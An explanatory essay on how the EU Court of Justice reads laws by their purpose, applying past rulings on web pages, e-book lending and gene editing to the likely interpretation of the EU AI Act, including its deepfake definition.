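# How courts may read AI laws by their purpose when the technology outruns the drafters

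## How courts use a law's purpose, and what the EU AI Act says its purpose is

Purposive interpretation, which European lawyers also call teleological interpretation, means reading a legal provision in light of its aim as well as its words. Judges in most legal systems do some of this, but they differ over how much weight the aim may have when it diverges from the text. American textualists hold that words keep the ordinary meaning they had at enactment, whatever the drafters hoped to achieve, while European judges have usually given purpose more weight. The difference matters little while a law's subject remains as the drafters knew it, but it matters much more if the subject changes and the wording stays the same.

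Artificial intelligence is such a subject. The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on the technology, in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Parliament and the Council adopted it in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Only the legislature can change its text, which takes months or years, while developers release new models several times a year. The Act's wording will clearly cover or exclude many new products. The cases that reach court will be the unclear ones, and a judge must then either leave the gap for the legislature or ask what the provision was for. In the EU, the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg (the Court) makes the final decision on such questions.

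### Wording, context, objectives

For decades, the Court of Justice has used a formula under which a judge must consider a provision's wording, its context and the objects of the rules it belongs to. The standard citation is *Merck v Hauptzollamt Hamburg-Jonas* (1983), which the finance court in Hamburg referred to the Court. The case concerned export refunds for Merck, a German company that made mannitol and sorbitol from sugar. Sir Gordon Slynn was the Advocate General, a member of the Court who publishes a reasoned, non-binding opinion before some judgments. He told the Court that the rules plainly aimed to cut the export refund wherever a production refund was "applicable", although the wording did not make this explicit. The formula developed in customs and farming disputes like this one. When the Court later had to decide whether a directive on minimum cage sizes left countries free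 to set stricter ones, it repeated the *Merck* formula and began with the wording.

Interpreting a law's wording is less simple in the EU than elsewhere, because all language versions of an EU law are equally authentic. Interpretation therefore involves comparing them, though in practice the Court of Justice does not do this in every case. Even where the versions agree, EU law has its own vocabulary, and a legal concept may not mean the same thing in EU law as in a member state's law. The classic account is in *CILFIT* (1982), which the Jean Monnet Program at New York University reprints in its teaching material.

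Context matters more than the formula suggests. In *Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri v BV* (2020), the Court held that a directive on compensation for victims of violent crime covered people attacked in their own country as well as those attacked in another, and it based this on the "wording" of Article 12(2). *The Court of Justice of the E.U.* (Petrić, 2023) points out that the wording alone does not settle the matter. The conclusion follows only from comparing Article 12(2), which does not expressly require a cross-border element, with other articles of the directive that do.

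Judges usually find a law's objective stated in the law itself or in an earlier judgment.

*CILFIT* also requires a judge to have regard to the objectives of EU law and to "its state of evolution" at the date of application. "Its" refers to the law, so a judge in 2030 will read a provision of 2024 beside the statutes, fundamental rights and judgments of 2030. The sentence doesn't mention the evolution of technology, so it gives less licence to update old laws than it may sound. The Court first used it for a modest purpose, to explain why a national supreme court should hesitate before treating a point of EU law as obvious. It does rule out the argument that a provision's meaning froze on the day of adoption. The Court repeated the sentence in *Consorzio Italian Management* in October 2021, according to a dataset of EU judgments on Hugging Face.

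### Recitals, effectiveness and the limit of the wording

EU laws contain unusually detailed evidence of their aims. Each opens with a preamble of numbered paragraphs, called recitals, that give reasons for the articles that follow. The AI Act has 180 recitals. Courts can use recitals to interpret the articles, but recitals are not legally binding.

The usual authority for this is the Court of Justice's *Nilsson & Ors* (1998), which arose from a Swedish prosecution over the insemination of four cows with semen from Belgian Blue bulls. The breed has overdeveloped muscles and, according to the charges, frequent difficult calvings. Swedish rules prohibited breeding liable to make animals suffer, but an EU directive forbade member states to obstruct the use of semen from bulls that another member state had accepted after the prescribed tests. The Swedish court asked whether the directive's preamble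 allowed national exceptions for animals with an undesirable pedigree. The Court of Justice answered that a preamble has no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from the actual provisions. In any case, the relevant passage of the preamble did not contradict the directive's provisions.

When the articles leave room for interpretation, though, a recital can sway how the Court reads them, and occasionally it has done more. In *Sturgeon* (2009) the Court described the articles of an act as "indissociably linked" to the reasons for it. Partly because a recital mentioned long delays, the Court then gave passengers on badly delayed flights the compensation that the regulation's articles granted only for cancelled ones. Airlines fought the ruling, and the Court confirmed it in 2012. Advocate General Michal Bobek has said that some cases seem to give recitals more weight than guidance.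 *Nilsson* is still the rule, but a lawyer relying on it alone would not have expected the result in *Sturgeon*.

Effectiveness, or *effet utile*, is the principle that EU law should be read so that it can achieve its aim in practice. Under the Court's settled formula, if a provision is open to several interpretations, judges should prefer the one that keeps it effective. Petrić distinguishes a weak version, in which a judge only rejects readings that would leave a provision without effect, from a strong one. Under the strong version, the judge looks for the reading with the greatest possible effect, which can extend a rule far beyond anything its drafters discussed. Bobek, who later became an Advocate General, complained in 2008 that the Court's purposive reasoning nearly always arrived at full effectiveness, as a principle "not allowing for any balancing or opposition".

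Courts can interpret a law this way only when its wording leaves room for more than one reading. If the wording is clear and precise, they may not use context or purpose to deprive it of effect. Lawyers call a reading that does so *contra legem*, against the wording of the law. One reason for the limit is democratic, because the legislature voted for a text. As Bobek put it in a later opinion, "Hopes, ideas, or wishes are not legally binding. The adopted text is." The other reason is legal certainty, the principle that people must be able to know in advance what the law requires of them. This principle constrains courts most when the result is a fine.

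The limit can be hard to apply because a court must first decide whether the text is clear. In *BV*, the Court concluded that the text was clear only after looking at the neighbouring articles. A phrase that seemed clear when it was written can also become unclear when something appears that the drafters never pictured.

### How often the Court argues from purpose

The Court has a reputation for being teleological, meaning that it puts a law's aims above its text and favours more European integration whenever it can. Petrić, who teaches EU law at the University of Zagreb, thinks the label is misleading and proposes "contextualist" instead. The reputation rests on landmark judgments, which are at most a dozen of the nearly one thousand the Court decides each year. To study the Court's ordinary work, Petrić examined 102 references that national courts sent to it between mid-2018 and 2020, about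 a seventh of the total for the period. They came from courts in 21 countries and contained 135 questions of interpretation, on subjects ranging from customs to asylum. The table shows how many questions the Court answered using each kind of argument. Most answers combined several.

| Argument in the Court's answer | Questions, out of 135 |
|---|---|
| Earlier judgments | 112 |
| Consistency with other provisions | 111 |
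| Purpose of the provision or the act | 88 |
| Wording | 76 |
| Consequences of a reading | 41 |
| Intention of the legislature | 40 |
| General principles of EU law | 39 |
| Analogy | 38 |
| Effectiveness or redundancy | 22 |
| A moral or political value standing alone | 1 |

Two of the cases bear directly on new technology and enforcement gaps. *Constantin Film Verleih* (2020) concerned people who had uploaded films in breach of copyright. A 2004 directive allowed rightholders to obtain infringers' "addresses", and Germany's Federal Court of Justice proposed to include email and IP addresses. It argued from the directive's purpose: the directive existed to make enforcement effective, platforms often held no postal address, and the term needed a "dynamic" reading to keep pace with technology. The EU Court of Justice rejected this reading. In everyday language an address is a place, and other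 EU laws and the drafting history supported that meaning. The directive set only a minimum, and member states could give rightholders more if they wished. It also balanced property against privacy and free expression, so its aim was not only to make enforcement as effective as possible for rightholders. Email was commonplace in 2004, so the legislature's silence about it is easier to read as a choice than silence about something not yet invented.

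The second case, *F.O.* (2021), began with a roadside check in France. A bus driver for a German company had driven through Germany without his card in the tachograph, the device that records driving hours. France's highest ordinary court was inclined to let French authorities punish the offence in Germany, for the sake of road safety and working conditions, and the Commission agreed. The Court held that the text and the surrounding provisions did not permit this, and that the legislature could amend the regulations if the outcome was bad for safety.

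By Petrić's criteria, 64 of the 135 outcomes favoured integration, 17 went against it and 54 were neutral, including the customs classification of a copper rod.

The counts show that the Court does not ignore text and scheme, but purpose still appears in 88 answers, more often than wording. Frequency is also a poor measure of weight. The Court cites its earlier judgments almost automatically, and Petrić concedes that these citations often contain an argument from purpose. He also treats purposes that a judge finds in the act itself as something close to context, so part of the dispute is about classification. The sample was not random, because it came from an earlier project on references in which the national court had proposed its own answer.

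More important for AI, only seven of the 102 cases went to the Grand Chamber, the large formation that hears difficult or important matters. The first disputes over autonomous software may well resemble those seven more than the copper rod case. Critics and defenders agree on the routine cases. Gunnar Beck, one of the critics Petrić quotes, finds that in those cases the Court rarely reaches a purposive result opposed to the literal one. A party that wants the AI Act read broadly would be wise to rely on its text or scheme as well as its aims.

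### The aims and structure of the AI Act

The AI Act states several aims in its purpose clause, Article 1(1), and in Recital 1, which closely parallels it. These are a better functioning internal market, the uptake of "human centric and trustworthy" AI, a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights (expressly including democracy, the rule of law and the environment), and support for innovation. Recital 1 also mentions the free movement of AI-based goods and services across borders, which member states may not restrict unless the Act explicitly authorises them to.

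These aims can conflict. Suppose a court must decide whether a borderline tool for sorting job applications counts as high-risk under the Act. Protecting fundamental rights favors the high-risk label, while supporting innovation weighs against it, because the label brings costs that a small developer may be unable to bear. The internal market aim can support either a broad or a narrow reading, because a broad one puts more products under one set of European rules and a narrow one lets more of them reach the market without special checks. Bobek warned in *BV* of the game of "choose the recital you like", which can justify any result the reader wants, and the AI Act's purpose clause makes this unusually easy.

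In the rare cases where purposes conflict, the Court has to weigh them, which Petrić describes it as doing through constitutional values and a proportionality test. Usually the Court identifies a single relevant purpose for the provision in front of it. For the AI Act, that makes the aim of the particular article a better guide than Article 1(1). The purpose of a duty to report serious incidents is easy to work out, whereas the two halves of the sentence in Article 1(1) give different purposes for the Act as a whole.

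The Act's structure matters as much as its aims, because the Court will treat that structure as context. The Act follows the pattern of EU product-safety law, which governs toys, lifts and medical devices. Most duties fall on the provider, the firm that develops a system and releases it under its own name. Placing a system on the market or putting it into service usually triggers these duties. The Act defines placing on the market as first making a system or model available on the EU market. It defines putting into service as supplying a system for first use, either to a deployer (whoever uses it under their own authority) or for the provider's own use in the EU. The Act bans a few practices outright. High-risk systems must pass checks before sale and meet requirements on matters such as documentation and human oversight. Some others, including chatbots, have transparency duties, and most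 systems have few specific duties or none.

Much of the EU AI Act depends on a system's "intended purpose", the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This test makes sense for a lift but suits a large language model badly, because such a model has no single use.

The legislature saw the difficulty during the negotiations and added a separate tier for general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can perform many distinct tasks. Their providers must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.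 The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supervises this tier, while national authorities enforce most of the rest of the Act.

The Act regulates products by their use and models by their capability. An argument from context may lead to different results depending on which of these two schemes a judge treats as the background.

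### A small test: the word "existing"

The definition of a deepfake is a convenient test of the method because the dispute is over one word. Article 3(60) applies the term to a picture, recording or video that AI has made or altered, if it "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and people would wrongly take it for genuine. Under Article 50(4), anyone who deploys a system to make such content must disclose that it is artificial.

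Suppose a synthetic news clip shows a flood that never happened, in an invented town with invented residents. Read literally, the definition of a deepfake does not cover the clip, because nothing in it is "existing". The duty to disclose therefore does not apply. If the clip showed the same flood in Rotterdam, it would count as a deepfake, because Rotterdam exists.

Łabuz (2025), in *A Teleological Interpretation of the Definition of DeepFakes*, argues against a narrow linguistic reading of the definition because it could exclude some synthetic media from the transparency rules entirely. Łabuz proposes interpreting the definition by its purpose, supported by the Act's overall structure, so that it includes deepfakes that show no identifiable pre-existing person, object, place, entity or event. This would better fit the regulation's goals and complete its system of values.

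Courts start with the wording. The German and French versions contain the same limit as the English "existing", using *wirklichen* ("real") and *existants*. Read literally, though, the definition would seem to exclude a fabricated speech by Churchill because he no longer exists, and hardly anyone would want that. The verb "resembles" also allows a broader reading. An invented town resembles existing towns, so one could say that content need only look like the kind of thing that exists, without depicting a particular one.

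This second argument makes the word "existing" redundant. The definition already requires that the content would pass as authentic, and content that would pass as authentic always looks like the kind of thing that exists. The weak version of the effectiveness principle therefore counts against the reading that the law's purpose supports.

The context also mostly weighs against Łabuz's broad reading. Recital 134, which explains the disclosure duty, repeats the word "existing". Article 50(2) also requires providers of generative systems to mark synthetic output in machine-readable form, whether or not it is a deepfake, so the invented flood is not entirely outside the Act. A defender of the broad reading can reply that a viewer scrolling past the clip never sees a machine-readable mark. The recitals mention misinformation, manipulation and fraud, and a clip of a wholly fictitious disaster can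 be used for all three, so the Act's purpose favours Łabuz's reading.

*Constantin Film Verleih* suggests how a court might resolve it. A broad reading would have helped enforcement there too, but the Court relied on the ordinary meaning of the word and on evidence that the legislature had chosen to limit the provision's scope. The literal reading of "existing" looks stronger, though not by much, because "resembles" gives a judge some textual support for a broader reading that "addresses" did not.

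### How a question reaches the Court

The deepfake question would probably arrive as a preliminary reference, a question on the meaning of EU law that a national court sends to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. For example, a national authority might penalise a deployer, who then contests the penalty in a national court. The judge suspends the case and asks what Article 3(60) means. The Court interprets the provision, and the national judge applies that interpretation to the facts. The parties cannot compel a reference, and the judge may make one without their request.

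Any court in a member state may refer a question of EU law to the Court of Justice. A court whose decisions cannot be appealed must do so unless, under *CILFIT*, the question is irrelevant to the outcome, the Court has already answered it, or the correct answer is so obvious as to leave no reasonable doubt. To rely on the last exception, the judge must be convinced that the courts of the other member states and the Court itself would find the answer equally obvious, which will seldom be easy with a new statute about a new technology. The materials that the Jean Monnet Program collects show how broadly the Court has interpreted the power to refer. In *Rheinmühlen-Düsseldorf* (1974), it held that a national rule binding lower courts to the rulings of higher ones cannot take away their power to refer. But it has denied that power to private arbitrators whose authority comes only from the parties'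 agreement, so a commercial dispute over an AI system that goes to arbitration reaches the Court only if an ordinary court later takes it up.

National judges also shape what the Court has to consider. In Petrić's sample, the referring court often urged a dynamic reading, as the German judges did over email addresses, but the Court was reluctant to adopt one.

Disputes about general-purpose models will more often reach the courts by a different route, because the Commission enforces the Act against the providers of these models and can fine them. Any person may challenge a decision addressed to them, as the Court of Justice set out in its report on its work in 2002. The applicant has two months to bring the case before the General Court, formerly the Court of First Instance. Appeals on points of law go to the Court of Justice. Unlike in a reference, the judges have a full record, because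 the Commission has already interpreted the Act and applied it to a particular company, and they decide whether its decision stands.

A model provider that thinks the Commission has read the AI Act too strictly only has to show that the decision is addressed to it, but outsiders who think the reading too lenient have a much harder time bringing a challenge. In *Unión de Pequeños Agricultores* (2002), an association of farmers tried to annul a Council regulation, and the Court kept its strict conditions for such actions although its Advocate General had argued otherwise. The Lisbon Treaty later relaxed these conditions for some measures, but outsiders must still normally show that a decision concerns them directly and individually, which few competitors and hardly any campaign groups can do.

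## Web pages, e-books and gene editing: EU judgments on technology newer than the law

The three disputes in this section reached the Court of Justice as preliminary references. In each, a national judge asked whether words in an older EU law covered a technology that the drafters knew little or nothing about. A court can decide this by asking what the legislature could have had in mind when it adopted the text, which ties the provision to the technology of that date. Or it can ask what the words can mean today, given the provision's purpose. European lawyers call the second approach dynamic interpretation, and British judges have a related idea when they describe a statute as "always speaking". The Court of Justice has not committed itself to either approach and has used both, sometimes in the same judgment.

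### A parish website and the word "transfer"

Bodil Lindqvist was a maintenance worker who also served as a catechist in the Swedish parish of Alseda. At the end of 1998, after taking a course that required her to build a home page, she set up web pages for parishioners preparing for confirmation. The pages described her and 18 colleagues in a mildly humorous way and listed their jobs, hobbies and often their telephone numbers. She wrote in one entry that a colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time on medical grounds. Lindqvist had not asked for anyone's consent, and she took the pages down when she learned that some colleagues disliked them. A prosecutor charged her anyway, and a district court fined her 4,000 kronor.

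One charge was that she had transferred personal data to a third country, meaning a country outside the EU, without permission. The charge was based on Sweden's implementation of Article 25 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which allowed such transfers only if the third country ensured an adequate level of protection. The directive did not define "transfer". The appeal court asked whether putting personal data on a page stored on a Swedish server counted as a transfer because anyone in the world with an internet connection could open the page.

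The Commission and the Swedish government thought that posting personal data on a web page transferred them abroad, even if nobody there had ever looked. Their reading suited the directive's general aim of protecting privacy, since posting a colleague's medical details from Sweden does not make them any safer abroad. The Dutch government replied that a transfer is an intentional act of sending data out of the country. The British government distinguished sending data to a country from making them accessible there, and argued that a transfer goes from one person and place to another.

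In *Lindqvist* (2003), the European Court of Justice first considered how web pages worked in the 1990s. The author sent the data to a hosting company, and a reader abroad had to go online and fetch them. Lindqvist's pages could not send data automatically to people who had not looked for them, so nothing passed directly from her to a reader in a third country. The Court then turned to the chapter of the directive that contained Article 25. That chapter was a special regime added to the general rules on lawful processing, and it had no provision on the internet. In particular, it had no criterion for deciding where a hosting company's operations take place, although the company's computers may be in several countries without its customers knowing.

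Given the state of the internet when the directive was drawn up, and the lack of such criteria, the Court held that "one cannot presume" that the legislature meant "transfer" to cover what Lindqvist had done. The Commission had first proposed the directive in 1990, before the World Wide Web was open to the public. The Court also reasoned that the opposite reading would turn a special regime for data exports into a general regime for the web, because every upload of personal data would be a transfer to every country with internet access. If the Commission then found that even one of those countries gave inadequate protection, the member states would have to stop people putting any personal data on the internet.

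This second argument is stronger than the one about the drafters. Earlier in the same judgment, the Court had held that loading personal data onto a web page is "processing" by automatic means. There it looked at "current technical and computer procedures" and did not ask what the drafters had known, although the internet was just as undeveloped when they defined processing. The definition was also broad, covering any operation on personal data, including making them available. The Court read "data concerning health" widely, expressly because of the directive's purpose, so the mention of the injured foot counted. And it confined the exception for household activities to private and family life, which does not include publishing to an indefinite number of people. Lindqvist's pages therefore fell under the directive's main rules whatever "transfer" meant, and her colleagues lost little protection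 when the Court refused to read Article 25 more broadly.

The Court also limited its refusal to the case of an individual whose hosting company is established in a member state, and it did not rule on what the hosting company itself does with the data. When the General Data Protection Regulation replaced the directive in 2018, the legislature again left "transfer" undefined.

### Lending an e-book

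Thirteen years later, in *VOB v Stichting Leenrecht* (2016), the Court reached the opposite result on a word that looks no more flexible. The case concerned a 1992 directive, which the legislature re-enacted in 2006 in nearly identical terms. The directive gives authors the exclusive right to authorise or prohibit the lending of "originals and copies" of their works. Member states may make an exception for public libraries if authors receive some payment.

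Dutch libraries lent printed books under such an exception and paid a lump sum to a foundation, Stichting Leenrecht, which passed it on to rightholders. They needed licences to lend e-books. The University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law and a consultancy had concluded, in a report commissioned by the Dutch government, that the exception did not cover e-books. The government drafted a law for a national digital library on that basis. The libraries' association, VOB, asked a court in The Hague to declare that existing law already covered digital lending.

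Although VOB represented libraries, it was in effect asking the court to broaden an exclusive right of authors, because the exception libraries needed applies only to lending. If supplying an e-book for three weeks was not lending, libraries could not rely on the exception, and publishers could refuse a licence or set any price they liked. Two organisations representing authors and artists supported the libraries, saying that licence fees mostly benefited publishers and other intermediaries, whereas the exception would guarantee authors a payment. The Dutch publishers' association opposed the claim.

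VOB limited its claim to the "one copy, one user" system, in which a library places a digital copy on its server and a borrower downloads it. Nobody else can download that copy during the loan, and the borrower's file stops working when the loan ends.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who returned to old copyright rules and new technology in a 2026 opinion on generative AI, accepted that the legislature of 1992 had not contemplated the lending of e-books, because commercially viable ones hardly existed. He still thought it "imperative" to interpret legal acts in light of developments in technology, markets and behaviour. His main argument was that technology outruns the legislative process so easily that a rule may be obsolete soon after its adoption, as had happened to the directive's own provisions on renting cassettes, CDs and DVDs. Only an updated reading, he argued, could keep such rules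 effective. He also cited recital 4 of the directive, which said that copyright must adapt to new economic developments, and he saw no way for it to do so except through interpretation.

One objection is that the legislature can amend the directive, and that it re-enacted the lending rules in 2006 without changing them for e-books. But Szpunar had other arguments besides the slowness of lawmakers. He argued that a person who borrows a book wants to learn its contents without keeping a copy, whether the book is a file or a bound volume. He considered searchable text and remote access secondary to that. He also feared that libraries would lose their ancient role in spreading culture if publishers could decide which e-books they might lend.

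Szpunar then tested his reading against the wording, reversing the usual order. He found that a "copy" is whatever results from an act of reproduction, on paper or not, and pointed out that in *UsedSoft* (2012) the Court had already treated a downloaded computer program as a copy. In a footnote, he extended the principle to much older texts, writing that the United States Constitution and clauses of Magna Carta still apply partly because nobody now reads them as people did in the time of George Washington or King John.

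The Court accepted his result but reasoned more cautiously. It found that the text did not settle whether "copies" included digital ones, then asked whether anything required excluding them in all cases. It did not lay down a general principle that interpretation must follow technology.

An agreed statement attached to the 1996 WIPO Copyright Treaty limits "copies", for commercial rental, to those that can circulate as tangible objects. The treaty binds the EU, so the Court accepted that rental under the directive covers only physical copies. But the statement did not deal with lending, which the directive defines separately. The word "copies" therefore has two meanings in a single sentence of Article 1, a narrow one for rental and a wider one for lending.

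The drafting history was also awkward, because the Commission had said in the explanatory memorandum to its original proposal that it wanted to exclude works supplied by electronic transmission. The Court observed that this exclusion never appeared in the text. The memorandum's examples were also all films, and digital books were then so little used that nobody could presume the Commission had thought of them. The immaturity of the technology therefore counted against excluding it, whereas in *Lindqvist* it had counted against inclusion.

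Having found nothing that barred the directive from covering digital lending, the Court turned to the directive's purpose. It reasoned that digital lending was plainly one of the new forms of exploitation mentioned in recital 4, and that excluding it entirely would conflict with the high level of protection that authors are meant to have under EU copyright law.

That brought digital lending within the authors' right, but the libraries also needed the exception, and courts interpret exceptions strictly. The Court weighed this rule against the need to keep the exception effective, and concluded that the exception may cover digital loans with "essentially similar characteristics" to the lending of printed books. The "one copy, one user" model met this test because only one person at a time can download the file, so the library cannot lend more than it could with a printed copy, and the loan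 ends after a limited period. The judgment does not support letting a thousand readers download the same file at once. Breemen (2017), in *E-lending according to the ECJ*, sees the decision as focused on functions and similar characteristics.

The Court added that libraries may not use the exception to lend copies from an unlawful source. The exception itself contains no such limit, but the Court derived one from the directive's aim of combating piracy. It thus used the directive's purposes both to extend the exception to a new technology and to narrow it.

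### Gene editing and the mutagenesis exemption

Plant breeders have long used mutagenesis, which alters an organism's genome without, in principle, inserting foreign DNA. In the older form, they expose plants to radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, then keep the useful ones. Newer, directed methods let them change a chosen gene. Most people associate genetic modification with transgenesis, which inserts genes from another organism.

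A 2001 EU directive requires a risk assessment and an authorisation before anyone releases a genetically modified organism (GMO) into the environment or puts it on the market. It exempts organisms obtained by certain listed techniques, the first of which is given as the single word "mutagenesis". The exemption does not cover techniques that use recombinant nucleic acid molecules, which scientists assemble in the laboratory, or that use most other GMOs.

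A French farmers' union, the Confédération paysanne, and eight environmental associations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to overturn the French version of this exemption. They also wanted a ban on herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape varieties produced by mutagenesis. The campaigners called such plants "new hidden GMOs", according to Seed World's *So, What Did The Advocate General Bobek Say Exactly?* (2018). They argued that mutagenesis could now produce the same herbicide resistance as transgenesis, with similar dangers, such as resistant weeds and heavier spraying. The French government answered that any such dangers came from how farmers grow the plants, and that the new mutations resembled spontaneous ones. The Conseil d'État noted that breeders had used the conventional methods for decades without identified risks, but thought nobody could yet be certain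 about the risks of the new ones.

Michal Bobek, the Advocate General, would have exempted both old and new mutagenesis techniques. He agreed that an organism made by mutagenesis can be a GMO, since the definition requires only an alteration that does not occur naturally. But the exemption names a generic category, and he thought such a category should cover everything people understand as part of it when the case arises, including later inventions. According to the Court's press release, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-528/16* (2018), he found nothing in the directive's history or internal logic to show that the legislature meant to exempt only the safe techniques of 2001. The only distinction he considered relevant was the one the legislature had written into the annex, about recombinant molecules and other GMOs.

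Courthouse News quoted the principle behind this, that interpretation "must react to the societal evolution, both technical and social". Bobek gave "vehicle" and "means of communication" as examples of terms whose meaning changes over time. Although dynamic readings are usually discussed as a way to extend regulation, Bobek's would have reduced it, because the word he read more broadly was in an exemption.

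Bobek did not think this would leave the new plants beyond control, because member states could regulate them where the EU had not. He also held that the legislature must keep its laws reasonably up to date, above all where the precautionary principle applies, which lets authorities act against a risk before science has confirmed it. A court can take that duty into account when reviewing whether a law is still valid. However, he saw no ground for striking down the exemption.

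In *Confédération paysanne* (2018), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Justice disagreed with him about new techniques. It first held that all the mutagenesis at issue, old and new, produces GMOs. It reasoned that the directive's list of techniques that count as genetic modification begins with "inter alia", so a technique could count without being listed, and that the exemption itself calls mutagenesis a technique of genetic modification.

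By contrast, the Court read the exemption strictly, because it departed from the directive's general obligations. The word "mutagenesis" alone did not conclusively show which techniques the legislature meant to exclude, so the Court turned to recital 17, under which the directive should not apply to certain techniques with a history of conventional use and "a long safety record". Directed mutagenesis had appeared, or had mostly developed, after 2001 and had no such record. Its risks might prove similar to those of transgenesis, because altering a gene directly can have the same effect as adding a foreign one. Breeders could also use it to produce modified varieties at a rate and in quantities quite unlike those of the random methods. Exempting every kind of mutagenesis would compromise the directive's aim of protecting health and the environment, and would disregard the precautionary principle.

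The disagreement is largely about the legal effect of a recital. Recital 17 can be read as explaining why the legislature put mutagenesis on the list, or as setting a test that each technique on the list must pass. The annex supports the first reading, because the legislature attached one express condition to the exemption and could have attached another. *Nilsson* also supports it, since a recital cannot justify departing from an article. The Court avoided this difficulty by finding the word "mutagenesis" unclear, though it is doubtful whether anybody thought so before gene editing. In favour of the second reading, recital 17 refers only to "certain" techniques, and under Bobek's reading the exemption would have grown with every advance in mutagenesis, however powerful.

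The Court's account of the risks came mainly from the Conseil d'État, as is normal in a preliminary reference. This matters to anyone hoping to use the judgment in a dispute over AI, because a referring judge who describes a new technique as possibly dangerous has already done much to bring it under a precautionary law. The choice of judges explains less of the outcome, since Lars Bay Larsen, who had presided over the e-book case twenty months earlier, was the judge responsible for preparing this one.

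### The 2023 correction and the 2026 regulation

The 2018 judgment left it unclear whether a technique's date mattered. In its reasoning the Court referred to techniques that had appeared or mostly developed since the directive's adoption, but in its formal answer it mentioned only conventional use and a safety record. In 2020 the Conseil d'État ruled that the exemption did not cover techniques that had emerged or mainly developed after the directive, and it included *in vitro* random mutagenesis among them, as Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies status of in vitro random mutagenesis* recounts. In the *in vitro* method, breeders expose cells in a laboratory culture to radiation or chemicals, while in the older *in vivo* method they expose whole plants or parts of them. The farmers' union and its allies went back to the Conseil d'État to have the ruling applied, and it made a second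 reference to the Court.

According to an expert opinion for the German nature conservation agency, BfN (2023), the question in the new case, C-688/21, was whether the exemption for random mutagenesis in living plants also covers the same technique *in vitro*. The Court decided in February 2023 that it does, provided that breeders have conventionally used the technique *in vivo* with a long safety record, according to the Court's press release, *Techniques of genetic modification* (2023). A modified technique loses the exemption if the genetic changes it produces differ from those of the established technique in kind or in the rate at which they occur. If every modification removed the exemption, it would cover very little.

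After this second judgment, a technique's effects matter more than when it was developed. Article 111 of the AI Act raises a similar problem, because it exempts many high-risk systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. To decide whether an updated system has changed enough, a court could ask, as in 2023, whether it now does something different in kind or only the same thing by a slightly different method.

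In November 2019 the Council responded to the 2018 judgment by asking the Commission for a study and, if appropriate, a proposal (decision quoted in Bocken 2021). The Council was concerned partly about enforcement, because inspectors cannot always tell a gene-edited plant from one that mutated naturally. The Commission proposed new rules in 2023, and Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement in December 2025. The Council adopted its position on 21 April 2026, and Parliament approved it without amendment on 17 June. The result is Regulation (EU) 2026/1388, on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques. Its main effects are still to come, because it has a two-year implementation period after publication, according to OFI Magazine's *European Parliament passes landmark new genomic techniques regulation*.

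The regulation creates two categories of plant. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. According to ERA Portal Austria's *Council adopts new rules to boost sustainable and competitive EU food systems* (2026), the law treats these plants as equivalent to conventional varieties, and national authorities verify that a plant qualifies. Other gene-edited plants go into category 2 and stay under GMO rules. The compromise of December 2025 also kept herbicide-tolerant plants, the kind the French farmers had sued over, out of category 1. Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* describes the change as a move towards regulating plants by their final genetic make-up rather than by how breeders made them.

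Many gene-edited plants will therefore get roughly the freedom that Bobek would have given them in 2018, but with conditions that a court could not have imposed. A judge interpreting "mutagenesis" could decide only whether a technique was exempt, and could not create a middle category or a list of excluded traits.

When a court fills a gap in an old law, it also decides which side has to go to the legislature and wait for a change. Here the correction took nearly eight years from the first judgment, and breeders worked under the stricter regime throughout. If the Court had followed Bobek, the farmers' union and the environmental groups would have had to wait instead, with national legislation as their main remedy in the meantime.

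### Why some words stretched and others did not

The three original judgments contain five decisions on whether older words reached a newer thing.

| Words | Type of provision | What the wide reading would bring in | Did the words cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "processing" | General scope of the law | Web pages containing personal data | Yes |
| "transfer to a third country" | Special duty | Every upload of personal data, for every connected country | No |
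| "lending" | Exclusive right with an exception | Temporary loans, one reader per copy | Yes |
| "genetically modified organism" | General scope of the law | Plants from old and new mutagenesis | Yes |
| "mutagenesis" | Exemption | Directed techniques with uncertain risks | No |

The Court could extend a term to new technology only if the text left room for it, but that room rarely decided the case. When the Court refused in *Constantin Film Verleih* to count email addresses as "addresses", it could rely on everyday language. It could not do so in *Lindqvist*, where the disputed word was undefined and the Commission's reading was possible. "Mutagenesis" was the easiest of the five terms to extend, because directed mutagenesis is mutagenesis in any ordinary sense of the word, but the Court still declined to extend it.

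Whether the new technology did the same job as the old one mattered more, but the answer depends on what a judge compares. For a borrower, an e-book on loan does the job of a printed one. Directed mutagenesis also does the breeder's old job, altering a genome without foreign DNA, but more precisely. The Court compared the risks instead and found that the new methods might belong with transgenesis. In both cases it used the law's purpose to decide what to compare. The purpose was access to books and payment for authors in the e-book case, and control of environmental risk in the gene-editing case. Functional equivalence is therefore a way of applying a law's purpose, and parties who disagree about that purpose will disagree about what is equivalent.

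The Court read the definitions that set a law's general scope broadly and the exemptions strictly, including the one for household activities in *Lindqvist*. It did extend the libraries' exception to e-books, but that exception requires libraries to ensure that authors are paid, so extending it preserved the protection that the directive exists to give. An exemption for gene-edited plants would have come with no comparable safeguard at EU level.

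The consequences of the Commission's reading help explain the refusal in *Lindqvist*. That reading would have applied a rule for data exports to almost everything online, and the page was subject to the rest of the directive in any case. In the e-book case, the Court could allow the new practice within limits because VOB had asked only for "one copy, one user". A claimant who had demanded unlimited digital lending might well have lost.

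The drafters' ignorance of the new technology influenced all three judgments, but the Court drew a different inference from it each time. It could not presume that the legislature meant to regulate web pages as transfers, or that the Commission meant to exclude e-books. It also refused to extend an old exemption to breeding methods that had mostly developed later. A legislature that never considered a technology has not decided how to treat it, so a court needs another basis for choosing the default.

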